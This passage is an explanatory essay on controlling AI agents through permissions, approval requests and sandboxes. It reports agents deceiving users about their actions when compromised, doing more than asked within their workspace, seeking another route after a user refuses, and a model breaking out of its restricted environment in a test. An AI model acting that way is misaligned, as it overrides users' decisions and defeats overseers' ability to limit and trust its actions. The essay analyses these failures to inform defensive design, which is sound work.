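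People seem to pay more attention to questions they can understand. Anthropic found that users reject 39% of the plans its agent proposes, compared with 3% of individual permission requests. They may often reject a plan because they want the work done differently rather than because they see a danger, but they appear to read it. *Let the Agent Do It?* (2026), a study of how software practitioners make these decisions, suggests showing users whether an action can be undone. A vendor could combine these ideas by letting the assistant archive mail freely and having it ask only before it permanently deletes something.

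Better wording in the request will not help if the agent's description of its action is false. *When a Permitted Action Completes a Forbidden Workflow* (2026) cites research showing that people rarely notice when an attacker uses a compromised agent to deceive them. The mail software should therefore write the request itself, using the actual recipient and attachment, instead of displaying the agent's description.

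### Where control lies

*AI as Normal Technology* (2025), by the computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, argues against treating AI as a coming superintelligence and holds that control lies largely in the systems and institutions around a model. A request for a persuasive email does not show whether the sender is advertising a product or stealing passwords, so better training cannot settle whether the email is harmful. An email provider, an employer or a court can often find out. On this view, society can manage unpredictable models with restricted access, audits and legal responsibility, as it manages other unreliable things.

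CaMeL stopped attacks without making either of its models more trustworthy. OpenAI's production set-up could reduce its model's tendency to compromise infrastructure by more than a hundredfold without changing the model's weights. The breaches in these tests required both a model that misbehaved and an environment that let the misbehaviour do damage.

Critics reply that an agent needs broad permissions to be worth using. The AgentDyn results are their best evidence, and Meta concedes that its rule rules out some sought-after uses, such as agents that work in the background with nobody available to approve their actions. Anthropic faces the same difficulty with sandboxes, which its *How we built Claude Code auto mode* describes as safe but "high-maintenance" because someone has to configure each new capability. A company under pressure to finish its work may loosen the limits or never set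 them up. Most organisations in IBM's study lacked proper access controls on their AI.

Despite this objection, an office might accept an assistant that completes fewer tasks, just as banks accept slower payments in exchange for a second signature. The objection is a stronger argument against Narayanan and Kapoor's confidence that institutions will impose limits than against their claim that limits work.

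Permissions also don't express everything a user wants. Practitioners in *Let the Agent Do It?* described agents that stayed within their permitted workspace but did more there than anyone had asked. When a user refuses a request, agents are designed to look for another way to finish the task, so a limit has to cover every route to the same harm, or the agent may simply take a different one. A vendor can reduce this weakness by restricting outcomes, such as the total amount paid in a day, instead of particular commands.

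The most serious objection to relying on limited permissions is that software enforces them, and more capable models are better at finding flaws in software. When a model breaks out of its restricted environment, as OpenAI's did in July 2026, how much it can reach depends on its unpredictable behaviour and no longer only on its predictable permissions.

How much this matters depends on the product. An email assistant that can only request a few fixed actions from a mail server has little opportunity to look for flaws in the server, unlike the models in OpenAI's hacking test. Its vendor can also keep the set of actions small enough to test thoroughly. A general-purpose agent that writes and runs its own programs can try far more things than anyone can check in advance. Its vendor still needs firm limits, but has to rely much more on how the model behaves when it reaches one.
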